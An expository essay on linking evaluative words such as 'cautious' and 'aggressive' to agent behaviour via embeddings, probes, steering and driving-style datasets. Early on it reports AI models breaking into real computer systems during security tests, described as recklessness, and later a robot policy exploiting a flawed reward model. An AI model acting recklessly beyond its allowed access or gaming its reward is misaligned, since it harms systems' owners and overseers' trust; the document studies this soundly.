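# Grounding evaluative words such as "cautious" and "aggressive" in agent behaviour

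## The question and the concepts behind it

Evaluative words such as "cautious", "aggressive", "gentle" and "reckless" describe how an agent acts and also judge the action. The agent may be a person, a robot, a self-driving car or a language model that operates a computer. To ground such a word is to link it to the behaviour it picks out. *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, 2023) defines grounding as connecting language to an intelligent being's internal representations of its experiences and feelings. Liu sorts adjectives into those that express feelings ("happy"), degrees on some metric ("tall") and perceived qualities ("beautiful"). "Cautious" does not fit neatly into one of these groups. Sensors can measure part of what it describes, such as low speed or a wide gap to obstacles, but the word also expresses approval or blame.

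The timing of a robot's movement can affect whether people call it "careful", even when its path stays the same. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm carried a cup from a table to the point where a person would take it, always along the same path. The 20 timings combined two overall speeds, five patterns of speeding up and slowing down, and the presence or absence of a pause. Sixty-one people each watched eight timings and described the robot in their own adjectives. "Careful", "cautious" and "deliberate" were all among the 15 most common words for the slow motions, but none of them was among the 15 most common for the fast ones.

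Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with words and designing four arm motions towards the same target to match them. The "hesitant" motion had five pauses and three slow retreats of five centimetres, while the "confident" one had a single pause, no retreat and twice the peak acceleration on the approach. For every motion, the 55 observers chose the intended word more often than any other. Movement experts had helped to tune the motions beforehand, so the result shows that such features are enough to evoke the word, though people may well use it for other motions too.

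Both studies connect words to motion through human observers. Whether an AI model's own representation of "careful" tracks the same features is a separate question, and it matters in practice because people already apply such words to AI agents. Users put them in instructions, such as telling a household robot to be gentle with the glasses. Developers can train an agent on a score for how well its behaviour fits a description. The words also appear in formal findings. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it named "recklessness" as one of two recurring faults. It defined recklessness in terms of behaviour, as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also reported figures from a simulated replication, in which Claude Mythos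 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models.

### Trajectories, vectors and projections

A trajectory is the sequence of situations an agent meets and actions it takes over a whole episode. Zhou and colleagues divide a robot arm's trajectory into the path and the timing along the path. A behavioural measure is a number computed from a trajectory, such as mean speed or the number of pauses.

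The policy is the rule or trained network that chooses the agent's next action. One policy produces many trajectories, so "careful" can describe a single delivery of a cup or the robot's general way of working, and the general claim needs more evidence. A reward is a number that rates how good some behaviour was, and training changes the policy so that it receives more reward. When developers can't write the reward as a formula, they use a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, for example from video and a written description of the task.

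An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word, a sentence, an image or a trajectory. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. Models also compute vectors at every layer as they run, and the values in these vectors are called activations. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them and ignores their length. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

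A direction is a vector that researchers treat as representing a concept. It is often the difference between the vectors of two opposed words, though there are several ways to compute it. Projecting another vector onto this direction gives a single number for how far that vector extends along it.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "careful" at (4, 3) and "careless" at (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit-length direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that trajectory A has the vector (1.2, 1.6) and trajectory B has the vector (1, 3). The projection of A is 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0, and that of B is 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.0, so B is more careful by projection. Cosine similarity reverses the order, because A points exactly along the direction (cosine 1) and B points slightly off it (about 0.95), so the choice of score can change which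 robot is called more careful.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces it from early word embeddings to the activations of present language models, where researchers have reported directions for sentiment, truthfulness and political ideology. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features have approximate directions, from a strong form that covers all or nearly all features. It also notes that directions can shift between layers or languages and are rarely exactly perpendicular to one another. Steering a model towards "cautious" may therefore also move it towards "slow" or "polite".

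### The hypothesis

Write τ for a trajectory, φ(τ) for its vector, and v_w for a direction of length 1 that stands for the word w. The score of the trajectory for that word is the projection

s_w(τ) = φ(τ) · v_w

Let m_w(τ) be a standard outside the model, either a behavioural measure or the rating of competent human judges. The hypothesis is that a word w has a direction v_w such that s_w(τ₁) > s_w(τ₂) when m_w(τ₁) > m_w(τ₂), for any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ from the same comparison class. No real direction will order every pair correctly, so in practice the hypothesis can hold only to some degree.

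The scores give only an order. In the example above, B scores 3.0 and A scores 2.0, which means B is more careful than A but not that B is 1.5 times as careful. The comparison class is the set of cases people compare against when they decide whether a word applies. For example, driving at 30 kilometres an hour is cautious on a motorway but reckless in a car park. The trajectory's vector and the word's direction must also be in the same space, either because one model embeds both or because a trained map connects them.

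With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred trajectories, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even groups drawn at random. The hypothesis that "there is a direction" is therefore meaningful only if v_w comes from the word, or if researchers test a fitted direction on trajectories they didn't use to fit it.

The standard m_w also needs to be chosen carefully, since one evaluative word can correspond to several measures. Zhou and colleagues had this problem when sorting the adjectives their observers used. "Deliberate" suggested low confidence with high ability, and "hesitant" suggested low confidence with low ability, but the researchers could not separate the two groups of words exactly.

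### Agreement, transfer and causal effect

The simplest test of the hypothesis is whether the projection ranks trajectories in the same order as the measure or the judges do. Researchers report this agreement as a correlation, as the share of pairs in the right order or, where trajectories fall into two groups, as the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

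Zhou and colleagues predicted observers' judgements of a robot arm without using embeddings. Their formulas use the timing of the arm's motion to predict how confident the robot will look, how heavy its load will seem and how natural its motion will look. The predictions correlated with observers' mean ratings at 0.86 to 0.93, while the same formulas fitted to random data averaged 0.3 or less. Motion therefore contains much of the information needed for such judgements, but this result doesn't show whether a language model's direction for the word captures that information.

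Transfer means that the ranking still holds in new tasks, scenes and bodies. In *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties*, Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues (2021) had a humanoid robot judge from its camera whether a person was moving an object carefully. The robot was right up to 81.3% of the time, but it did not recognise carefulness well enough in short movements without obstacles. Part of the difficulty may be that people take care for different reasons. *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (2021) lists an object's fragility, contents that may spill and sentimental value, and people may not move an heirloom the way they move a full glass.

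The direction v_w has a causal effect if moving along it changes behaviour in the way the word describes. The usual test is steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. If trajectory B's vector (1, 3) were such an activation, adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) would give (1.6, 3.8), and the score would rise from 3.0 to 4.0. That rise follows from arithmetic alone, but whether the arm then slows down or keeps the cup level depends on how the rest of the network uses the changed activation.

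Success in one of these tests does not imply success in the others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observed associations from the effects of interventions. An association is compatible with many causal explanations. Suppose that in a set of recordings every slow arm carries a full cup and every fast arm an empty one. A direction that registers only whether the cup is full will rank the arms perfectly for carefulness. It will fail when a fast arm carries a full cup, and pushing a policy along it may not change the motion. An intervention's effect on the tested cases also does not establish that the effect will transfer to new ones.

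A robot's control model can represent a word in an instruction without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied four robot policies that take written instructions. Two were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet in the two vision-language-action models, a simple linear classifier could identify the newly named object almost without error from the internal representation of the instruction. The changed words were nouns, so the result doesn't measure how robots respond to words such as "gently", but it would be surprising if those words controlled movement more reliably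 than object names do.

The same warning applies to the internal features of language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truth in the model Gemma 2, where a probe is a direction that detects a concept. They ranked the model's internal features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how much the model uses them to produce its answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, while removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%.

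Geometry partly explains why the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best direction for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The range runs from the mean difference, which is the line from the average of one group to the average of the other, to a direction that gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within each group. In the small example, suppose careful and careless trajectories differ on average by (3, 4), and the second number has four times the variance of the first within each group. If the two numbers vary independently, the best detector points along (3, 1), because the noisier second number gets less weight. But (3, 1) does not point from the average careless trajectory to the average careful one. In 59 of 60 combinations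 of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions nearer the mean difference than detection did.

Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that had an equal side effect on unrelated text. Any test of evaluative words needs a similar control, since a hard enough push may slow a robot simply by damaging its policy, and an observer could mistake the slowness for caution. They also found that detecting directions kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance when transferred from one model to another. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance.

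### Three sources of drift

Even a direction that passes every test may later fail. Drift is a change in the behaviour that a word's direction picks out. Its three sources are a changed context, further training of the model, and optimisation against the score.

Context can reverse a direction without any change to the model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted directions for "factuality" and "ethics" in Gemma 3, using questions with no preceding conversation. They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave a few examples of inverted answers. Factual and non-factual answers swapped places along the first direction, as did ethical and unethical answers along the second. A factuality direction fitted to withstand this trick still reversed during role-played conversations, but only for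 questions on the conversation's topic, not for general science questions. Steering along a direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. Of the two concepts, "ethics" is closer to an evaluative word for behaviour, but the study used the directions to score yes-or-no answers, not actions.

A change of wording can have a comparable effect in robotics. Some reward models in that field build on vision-language models, which learn from text together with images or video. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that these reward models can score the same trajectory differently when someone paraphrases the task description.

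Further training changes the model that a direction was fitted to, but the direction may still work or be easy to refit. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning, a round of extra training on narrower data, mostly preserved the distinctions that probes detect but moved their directions. The old probes lost accuracy, and refitting them recovered most of the loss. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a base model still worked on versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning, even though the representation had rotated. A measured change in a model's representations is therefore poor evidence on its own that a direction has failed.

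In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on robot demonstrations alone and measured how often its action representations could be matched to the right instruction. The rate began at 62.74%, dropped sharply and never returned to that level, while success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout. The researchers refitted the matching at every checkpoint, so a mere shift in direction cannot explain the drop. Success on altered tasks rose and fell with the matching rate. The instructions named tasks, and the researchers did not measure what happened to words describing manner.

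Optimisation against the score is a different kind of problem, because the scoring function can stay unchanged. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, and it may find trajectories that were rare when the score was checked. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer, using a visual reward model to score its attempts. Before training, the reward model separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.85. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of trials in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true record of task completion raised the success rate without a clear rise in that error.

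The overall AUROC of 0.85 hid the weakness because most failures in the initial sample made little progress and were easy to score low. Between successes and wrong-drawer openings, the AUROC was only 0.539, close to guessing. Training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, and opening the wrong drawer scored higher than most other failures. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. A score for "careful" could have the same fault if, for example, an arm that barely moved scored nearly as high as one that carried the cup well. Good agreement on a sample where such arms are rare would not reveal the fault.

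## What "cautious" and "aggressive" mean as measures of behaviour

To test whether a direction for "cautious" orders trajectories correctly, researchers need the outside standard m_w, which a single sensor reading rarely provides. Part of the difficulty comes from how such words work, which linguists and philosophers have studied with simpler examples such as "tall", "healthy" and "rude".

### Degrees and comparison classes

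"Cautious" and "aggressive" are gradable, meaning they apply in degrees. A driver can be very cautious, not cautious enough, or more cautious than another driver. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, describes an influential analysis in which "tall" relates a person to a height and the rest of the sentence determines which height matters. In "Kim is taller than Lee", the relevant height is Lee's. In "Kim is tall", no word supplies a height, so listeners take a standard from the context, often from a comparison class such as children of Kim's age.

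That standard can't be just the average of the class. Suppose Kim is 90 centimetres tall and Lee is 89.5. "Kim is taller than Lee" sounds fine, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong, even though Kim is above the average of the two. One explanation Kennedy discusses is that a tall person's height has to stand out from the class, and a half-centimetre difference doesn't. This would also explain why no exact height separates tall people from those who aren't.

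Some gradable words, such as "bent", have a fixed standard. If one rod is more bent than another, it is bent, whatever other rods look like. "Cautious" has no fixed standard by this test, and neither does "tall". A driver who is more cautious than a reckless one need not be cautious, just as someone who is taller than a short person need not be tall.

A projection puts drives in order, so it corresponds most closely to "more cautious than". Calling a single drive "cautious" also requires a threshold, which is imprecise and depends on the comparison class. Labelled datasets replace this imprecise threshold with an exact one. If we use a word's direction to classify drives, some of the errors near the threshold may therefore be cases that people would also find hard to judge.

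### Combining several measures

Caution has more than one dimension, unlike height. Sassoon (2013), in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives*, contrasts "long" with "healthy". "Long" can describe time or space, but never both at once, while "healthy" involves many respects, and we can ask "healthy in what respect?" We can ask the same about a cautious driver, who may keep a long gap behind the car ahead but overtake on bends.

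Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* discusses several ways to combine many respects into one verdict, including weighted sums, weighted products and counting the respects in which the word applies. The choice of method can change how agents rank. Suppose one driver scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for care in three respects, and another scores 0.6 in all three. The first driver has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, but the lower product, 0.08 against 0.22. A product suits cases where one serious fault outweighs everything else, as a life-threatening disease does when judging health.

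"Healthy except for high cholesterol" sounds natural, but "sick except for normal cholesterol" does not. Sassoon suggests this is because "healthy" tends to mean healthy in every respect, while "sick" tends to mean sick in at least one. An earlier corpus study of 1,300 phrases with "except", covering eight pairs of opposites, found the same tendency for positive and negative adjectives in general. If driving words follow this pattern, a careful driver must take care in every relevant respect, and one serious lapse, which an average could hide, is enough to make a driver careless.

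This matters for the hypothesis because a projection is itself a weighted sum. If the entries of a trajectory's vector were plain measures such as speed and headway, no direction could represent "careful in every respect". A trained encoder could compute such a combination before the projection, so the limit applies to vectors of plain measures but not necessarily to learned ones.

Even the comparison "more cautious than" may have no settled answer. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) argues this for "healthier than". It imagines Bill, who has great muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, and a series of Suzys, who all have somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill. Each Suzy has a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point where the answer changes. In D'Ambrosio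 and Hedden's account, this happens because a context often allows more than one way to combine dimensions such as heart and joint health. Some philosophers conclude that certain pairs have no order. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards the view that there is an order, but that it can be indeterminate which. If "cautious" works the same way, then on either view its meaning does not give a test one right answer for every pair of trajectories.

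The dimensions may also be measured on different kinds of scale. Headway in seconds has a true zero and equal steps, while a rating of courtesy may only put behaviours in order. Some philosophers see such differences as an obstacle to combining dimensions at all. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) argues that this obstacle comes from an overly restrictive view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways to combine them.

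### Two drivers on two roads

An invented example shows both problems. Ana and Ben each drive on a motorway and then on a street outside a school. Headway is the time a driver would take to reach the point where the car ahead is now. The figures after ± are standard deviations, which measure how much drivers on that road usually vary.

| Road and driver | Speed (km/h) | Headway (s) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
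|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, typical | 110 ± 10 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| Motorway, Ana | 110 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Motorway, Ben | 90 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| School street, typical | 30 ± 5 | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 2.0 ± 0.5 |
| School street, Ana | 35 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| School street, Ben | 25 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Dividing each driver's difference from the typical value by the standard deviation puts the measures on one scale, with the cautious side counted as positive. On the motorway Ana scores 0 for speed, +2 for headway and +1 for braking, an average of +1. In the school street she scores −1 on all three. If an average of +1 or more counts as cautious and −1 or less as aggressive, she is labelled "cautious" on the motorway and "aggressive" in the school street, although her headway is 2.5 seconds in both places and she drives 75 kilometres an hour slower in the school street.

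On the motorway, which driver counts as more cautious depends on how the three measures are weighted. Ben scores +2 for speed and 0 for the other two. If speed gets 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, Ben scores 1.2 and Ana 0.6, so Ben is more cautious. If headway gets 60% instead, Ana scores 1.4 and Ben 0.4, so Ana is. Both weightings are reasonable, since speed makes a crash more severe and headway gives a driver time to avoid one. In the school street, Ben scores +1 and Ana −1 under any weighting, because each driver has the same score on all three measures. A test that uses only such clear cases will make "cautious" look easier to measure than it is.

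The choice of unit also matters. In the school street, both drivers are about 24 metres behind the car ahead, because Ben's longer time headway covers the same distance at his lower speed. A researcher who recorded the gap in metres would find no difference in how closely they follow.

### Description and judgement

Even if everyone agreed on the measures and weights, calling the driving "reckless" would also condemn it. Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "generous" and "rude" thick because they combine a fairly specific description with an evaluation. Thin words, such as "good" and "bad", evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams, who held that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act.

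Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of such words can be separated. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, so a plain description leads to an evaluation. A reply in favour of separation, which follows an argument by R. M. Hare, replaces "rude" with "lewd". Many people accept that something is an overt sexual display but see nothing bad in it. If they can accept the description without the condemnation for "lewd", the same should be possible for "rude". Simon Blackburn and Pekka Väyrynen go further and place the evaluation in how people use such words, not in what the words mean. If they are right, "aggressive" could name a pattern of speed, spacing and braking, and the disapproval would come from the speaker.

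Foot's own answer was that a word can still apply when someone refuses to use it, just as dried plums are still prunes if someone refuses to call them that. John McDowell offers a different argument against separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers read it as showing that no purely descriptive condition is both necessary and sufficient for a thick word to apply. For example, tailgating, overtaking on a bend and speeding past a school have little in common as movements. They may belong together because each exposes other people to a risk without good reason, and "without good reason" is itself a judgement. An ambulance driver who has good reason might do all three without being reckless.

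If McDowell is right, no formula can capture "reckless" exactly, but one could still give a useful estimate. It could predict people's judgements well on ordinary commutes but fail on an ambulance run, where the same movements have a different justification. This is a reason to check any formula against human judges in situations where the justification varies. If the descriptive and evaluative parts of the word can be separated, a formula could in principle capture the descriptive part completely, but it would still need the right comparison class and weights.

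### Labelling driving styles at scale

Driving suits this kind of measurement because cars can record speed, acceleration and spacing continuously. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 real driving scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. They first used maps to sort the scenes into types, such as lane following, intersections and roundabouts. A vision-language model then added details such as whether there were pedestrians or a car ahead.

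Each scene received one label from rules and another from the vision-language model. The rules differ by scenario, and their thresholds come from how drivers in the dataset behave in that scenario, with adjustments by experts, so the label has a comparison class built in. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, high average speed, strong acceleration, uneven acceleration or speeding up at all is enough on its own for "aggressive". The label "conservative" requires a very low average speed, such as below 2 metres per second. The rule for "aggressive" follows the pattern Sassoon found for negative adjectives, where one respect is enough. Its weakness is that a driver who speeds up gently after a crossing could count as aggressive.

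The vision-language model answered questions about the same scenes, such as whether the car appeared cautious given how pedestrians were moving. It received the car's measured motion along with the video, so its labels are not fully independent of the rules.

Hao and colleagues inspected the labels by hand and found that both sources often detected aggressive driving. When the sources disagreed, each frequently caught real signs of aggression that the other had missed. The vision-language model tended to confuse conservative with normal driving, especially at low speed or in ambiguous interactions. The researchers therefore labelled a scene "aggressive" if either source did, "conservative" only if both did, and "normal" otherwise. People reviewed the borderline cases.

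This rule affects how common each style appears to be. If two independent sources each called 10% of scenes aggressive and 10% conservative, the combined labels would be 19% aggressive and 1% conservative. The real sources are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but in the same direction. In lane following, 10.8% of scenes are labelled aggressive and 4.1% conservative; in lane changes, 32.4% and 12.7%. These figures can't show that aggressive driving is more common than cautious driving, because the rule makes it easier for a scene to be labelled aggressive than conservative.

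The researchers also built a style-dependent score for driving policies. They adapted an existing driving score, leaving its checks for collisions and for staying on the road unchanged for every style. The limits on acceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes, are 20% looser for the aggressive style and 20% tighter for the conservative one. The shortest acceptable time to a possible collision is 0.8 seconds for aggressive, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative driving. Under this score, "aggressive" describes a preference to satisfy, without the disapproval the word usually carries, as the separable view allows.

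The part of the score for progress works differently. It compares the distance a policy covers in four seconds, d, with the distance the human driver covered, h:

progress = max(1 − 1.2 × ((d − h) / r)², 0)

Here r is a tolerance between 3 and 7 that grows with the human's distance. If the human covered 20 metres, r is 5, and a policy that covers 22.5 metres scores 0.7. The formula does not include the style label, so a policy can gain points by matching the individual driver's progress regardless of the label.

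Hao and colleagues tested four driving models with and without the label as an extra input. Three had higher overall scores with the label: DiffusionDrive rose from 79.33 to 84.10, TransFuser from 78.12 to 81.09 and WoTE from 79.56 to 81.38. The score of the simplest model, AD-MLP, which can't perceive its surroundings, fell from 63.72 to 60.02.

A further test suggests that most of DiffusionDrive's gain did not come from knowing the right style for each scene. With the "conservative" label everywhere, the trained model scored 83.90, only 0.20 below its score with the correct labels. With "aggressive" everywhere, it scored 83.04. Part of the reason is that the score does not penalise driving that is safer or smoother than the style requires. The label did change behaviour as expected, since the model made less progress and scored better on time to collision with the constant "conservative"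 label than with the constant "aggressive" one.

The models received each style as a code with one position per style, not as a word. The results therefore suggest that a three-way style label can shape driving, but they don't test how a language model represents "aggressive" or how a driving policy responds to a style given in words. The labels are also coarse, because the categories often became ambiguous or overlapped when the researchers tried more than three levels.

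### Whether drivers have a stable style

StyleDrive labels scenes, each a short piece of one drive, but calling a person a cautious driver implies a pattern that persists across drives. *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested for such patterns in 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 drivers in 115 vehicle models. It defined style as a consistent, driver-specific pattern in how a vehicle moves under similar conditions. The data contain no labels for cautious or aggressive drivers.

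The main task was to recognise drivers who were not in the training data. From five minutes of a driver's data, the model had to identify whether other drives came from the same person. A neural network trained to give similar vectors to driving by the same person reached an AUROC of .935. Classical descriptors, which are readable summaries of the car's signals, reached .707.

Much of this difference between drivers could come from their cars and roads. The type of situation, the speed range and the vehicle explained 29% to 60% of the variance in simple behaviour statistics. This range is a rough estimate of the size of the comparison-class problem, which is that a raw average of someone's speed or braking reflects their circumstances as well as their habits.

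Wang and colleagues therefore built 14,868 pairs of one-minute recordings that matched in vehicle model, type of situation and speed range, and in headway range when the driver was following another car. In half of the pairs, both recordings came from the same driver on different drives. The network's AUROC fell to .811, and the classical descriptors' AUROC fell to .550, close to chance.

The unmatched figure can be misleading. A model that used only front-camera video scored .937, about the same as the network that used vehicle signals, but dropped to .675 on matched pairs. Its representation also identified the route at 347 times the chance rate. When the researchers compared only drivers of the same vehicle model, without matching other conditions, the video model rose to .962 and the vehicle-signal network fell to .887. The video model was probably recognising places where people regularly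 drive. The vehicle signals also contained route information, at 197 times chance, so matching conditions is important for them too.

The .811 result is good evidence that drivers have recognisable habits beyond their usual roads and vehicle models, although most drivers appear with only one physical car. The researchers could test recognition across vehicle models for only seven drivers, with an average AUROC of .750, compared with .816 within a single vehicle. With so few drivers, the size of that drop is uncertain.

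A driver's recognisable habits may not be the ones people call cautious or aggressive. For example, a driver might stand out by a rhythm of small steering corrections, which has little to do with caution or aggression. Removing either the steering inputs or the pedal inputs from the network's data lowered recognition by about six points. Removing speed and acceleration, or the radar signals that measure the gap ahead, lowered it by at most 1.3 points. The network may have recovered some of the speed and gap information from other signals, but these results don't suggest that it relied mainly on speed and spacing.

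The matched test also removes some of what the adjectives describe. If Ana always keeps a long headway and Ben a short one, their car-following recordings will rarely form a matched pair. The near-chance result for classical descriptors therefore shows only that simple summaries carry little further information about the driver once speed and headway are roughly equal. Drivers may still have a stable preference for long or short gaps.

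Recognising a driver is also different from predicting what the driver will do. When Wang and colleagues used the vector that worked best for recognising drivers to help predict future motion, the prediction error did not improve. A vector for caution would need to improve such predictions, since calling someone cautious implies an expectation about how they will act.

### Agreement between people and measures

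A behavioural measure can stand in for people's judgement only if people largely agree with it and with one another. DriveDNA offers some evidence on whether people agree with such measures, for descriptions simpler than "cautious". Its rules tag one-minute recordings for eight behaviours, such as hard braking, close following and large headway. A recording counts as high on a behaviour if it ranks in the top fifth of recordings from the same type of situation, and low if it ranks in the bottom fifth.

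In a check of 240 recordings, a person watched the video beside the signal traces and judged whether each tag was right. Wang and colleagues report 93.0% agreement, leaving out 12 unsure answers. Agreement was 100% for slowing down on entering a curve and lowest, at 84.0%, for large headway, which they call the most subjective judgement. The low figure is not surprising, because "large", like "tall", depends on a comparison class. The reviewer also saw the signals the tags were based on, which probably made agreement easier. Because the check compares one person's judgement with a rule, it can't show whether two people would independently call the same driving cautious.

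The raw share of matching labels can overstate how well two raters agree. In StyleDrive's lane-following scenes, 85.1% of labels are normal, 10.8% aggressive and 4.1% conservative. Two raters labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 74% of scenes (0.851² + 0.108² + 0.041²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two raters agreed on 85% of these scenes, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.4. The same correction would apply to a word's direction that matched one rater's labels 85% of the time.

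People may find it easier to compare driving styles than to rate them. Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey note in *PECAN* that people struggle to rate a demonstration's style numerically, so they ask people to group demonstrations with similar styles instead. In their example, someone might group braking late at a red light with tailgating because both are aggressive. No single measure captures both actions, and someone who thinks the late braking is careless rather than aggressive might not group them together.

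## Finding a direction for an adjective in a text embedding

Testing the hypothesis requires both the standard m_w and the direction v_w. The direction usually comes from a text embedding, the vectors that a model trained on text assigns to words or sentences. There are several ways to derive a direction for "cautious" from these vectors, and they sometimes give different results.

### Opposed words, averaged pairs and sentences

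The simplest method subtracts the vector of an opposite. If t(w) is the vector of the word w, then

v = (t(cautious) − t(reckless)) / ‖t(cautious) − t(reckless)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The vector of "cautious" alone works badly, because almost all word vectors share a large component that has little to do with their particular meanings. Subtraction removes most of it.

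The result depends on the opposite. In an invented space of three dimensions, let "cautious" be (3, 3, 1), "reckless" (2, 1, −1) and "bold" (1, 4, −1). Both differences from "cautious" have length 3. Two other words, "chauffeur" at (0, 2, 1) and "learner" at (3, 0, 0), then have these projections:

| Opposite of "cautious" | Direction | "chauffeur" | "learner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reckless" | (1, 2, 2) / 3 | 2 | 1 |
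| "bold" | (2, −1, 2) / 3 | 0 | 2 |

The chauffeur ranks as more cautious than the learner when "reckless" is used as the opposite of "cautious", but the learner ranks higher when the opposite is "bold". Both rankings are sensible, since a learner can be timid and still make dangerous mistakes.

Researchers usually average over N pairs of opposites, with p_j the positive and n_j the negative word of pair j:

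v = (1/N) Σ_j (t(p_j) − t(n_j)) / ‖t(p_j) − t(n_j)‖

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) uses ten pairs for each direction. Dividing each difference by its length stops pairs that lie far apart from counting more than the others. Averaging makes the direction depend less on any single word, but the choice of pairs still matters. In the example, the average of the two rows is 1 for the chauffeur and 1.5 for the learner. With three pairs that point the same way as "cautious–reckless" and one like "cautious–bold", the order reverses, with averages of 1.5 for the chauffeur and 1.25 for the learner.

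The same subtraction works on whole sentences, for example "a car driving cautiously" minus "a car driving aggressively". The shared words fix the topic, which should narrow "aggressively" to its driving sense. Ideally the two sentences differ only in the target concept, as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" differ only in gender. This is hard for manner words, because swapping "cautiously" for "aggressively" also changes the implied speed and the speaker's approval.

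*Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (Bux, Rios and colleagues, 2026) compared bare adjectives with short phrases in six models that embed images and text in one space. Each model ranked 4,950 untextured grey 3D objects, such as chairs, jars and cars, along directions such as "elegant–messy". The average rank correlation between models was 0.36 with bare adjectives and 0.44 with phrases such as "an elegant chair". But agreement also rose, from 0.14 to 0.21, on pairs that have nothing to do with shape, such as "sweet–sour". The gap between relevant and irrelevant pairs stayed at 0.23, so phrases gave no clear advantage.

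### Semantic projection

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of averaged pairs against human judgement in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. They used GloVe, an older embedding that learns one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. Their version had 300 numbers per vector and was trained on 42 billion words of web text. They took nouns and names from nine categories, including animals, sports, professions and cities, and considered 17 features, such as size, speed, danger and intelligence. Not every feature suits every category, so they tested 52 combinations of category and feature.

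Three words defined each end of a scale. For danger, one end was "safe", "harmless" and "calm", and the other was "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening". The direction was the average of the nine differences between word vectors from opposite ends, which equals the mean of one group minus the mean of the other. About 25 people rated the items for each combination.

The correlation between projections and average human ratings had a median of 0.47 and exceeded 0.5 in 25 of the 52 combinations. A median of 65% of item pairs were in the same order as in the human ratings, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers projected onto one end of the scale without subtracting the other, the median correlation was 0.06.

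The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors. The method worked for danger in every category where the researchers tried it, but for intelligence only in some. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this variation, because the ratings were highly reliable (a median of 0.94 between halves of the raters).

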